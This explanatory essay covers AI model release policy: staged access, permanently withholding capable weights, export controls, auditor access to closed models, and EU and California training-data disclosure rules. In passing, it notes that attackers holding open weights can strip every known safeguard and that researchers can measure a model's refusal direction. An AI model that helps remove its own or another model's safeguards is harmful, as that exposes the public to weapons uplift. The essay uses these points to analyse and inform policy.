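A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few organisations, then to everyone through an interface, and finally as weights. It can reverse every stage except the last, and at each stage it can discover misuse that tests missed. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and let selected organisations use it for defensive security work. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, although its earlier Qwen models were among the most downloaded in the world.

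If restricted access lasts too long, defenders outside the chosen group lack tools that attackers may get from another developer. The company also decides who gets access, and may leave out people whose work is useful but awkward for it.

A stricter policy is to withhold the most capable models permanently. The main argument for it follows from the tampering tests. If a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and attackers who have the weights can remove every known safeguard, then keeping the weights private is the only remaining way to limit who gets that help. Even a very small chance of mass casualties could outweigh large and certain benefits to research.

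The case for withholding a model is weaker because other developers may soon publish something similar. According to WXXI News's summary, the *International AI Safety Report* puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, withholding a model mostly delays public access to similar capabilities. A year's delay could still be valuable if governments and companies used it to prepare, for example by repairing software that the next open model will be able to attack. But the letter's signatories and Stoica also object to leaving the most powerful systems in a few companies' hands, and a longer delay makes that problem worse.

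Governments may take some of these decisions away from developers. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

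### Researcher access to closed models

If developers withhold more models, outside researchers will need another way to study them. Some companies offer special access for research on defensive security, but Foerster told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities, meaning what a model could do for an attacker, find that access much harder to get.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues discussed ways to give auditors access to a model without publishing its weights. An auditor could work at the company's offices, or send the company code to run on the model and receive only the results. Contracts could protect trade secrets. This access would be enough for many of the experiments on refusal. For example, a researcher can measure a refusal direction using average activations and the model's replies after an edit, without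 having a copy of the weights.

Such an arrangement gives auditors less independence than downloading the model. The company could reject an experiment, limit computing time or insist on approving publication, as OpenAI did with METR's review of gpt-oss. Other teams could repeat the work only if the company kept the same version available and gave them access too. A regulator could remove some of these obstacles. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts to do the work, but it doesn't give ordinary researchers a right to apply.

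### What disclosure laws reveal about training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

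The Commission's template covers post-training as well as pre-training. Developers name the large public datasets they used and, for text they collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The template also asks about synthetic data and the models that generated it, which could help an auditor trace behaviour a model inherited through distillation.

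California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and the period of collection. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Unlike the European guidelines, the law counts someone who substantially modifies a system for public use as a developer, and mentions fine-tuning as an example. It could therefore apply to some people who publish altered models.

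Neither law requires developers to disclose the information that a bias audit needs most. A list of web domains doesn't show how many documents came from each one, what positions those documents took or what the filters removed. A developer could comply with both laws without revealing whether its fine-tuning data contained refusals on political subjects.

Outsiders can check these disclosures only in part. With the weights, they may be able to show that a developer left out a source, but not that its list is complete, and their estimates of proportions could expose only a gross error. They have even less evidence for a closed model. A regulator could check the disclosures much better by having an independent auditor draw a random sample from the corpus on the developer's own computers, label it, and publish the proportions and error rates. The developer would not have to publish the text.
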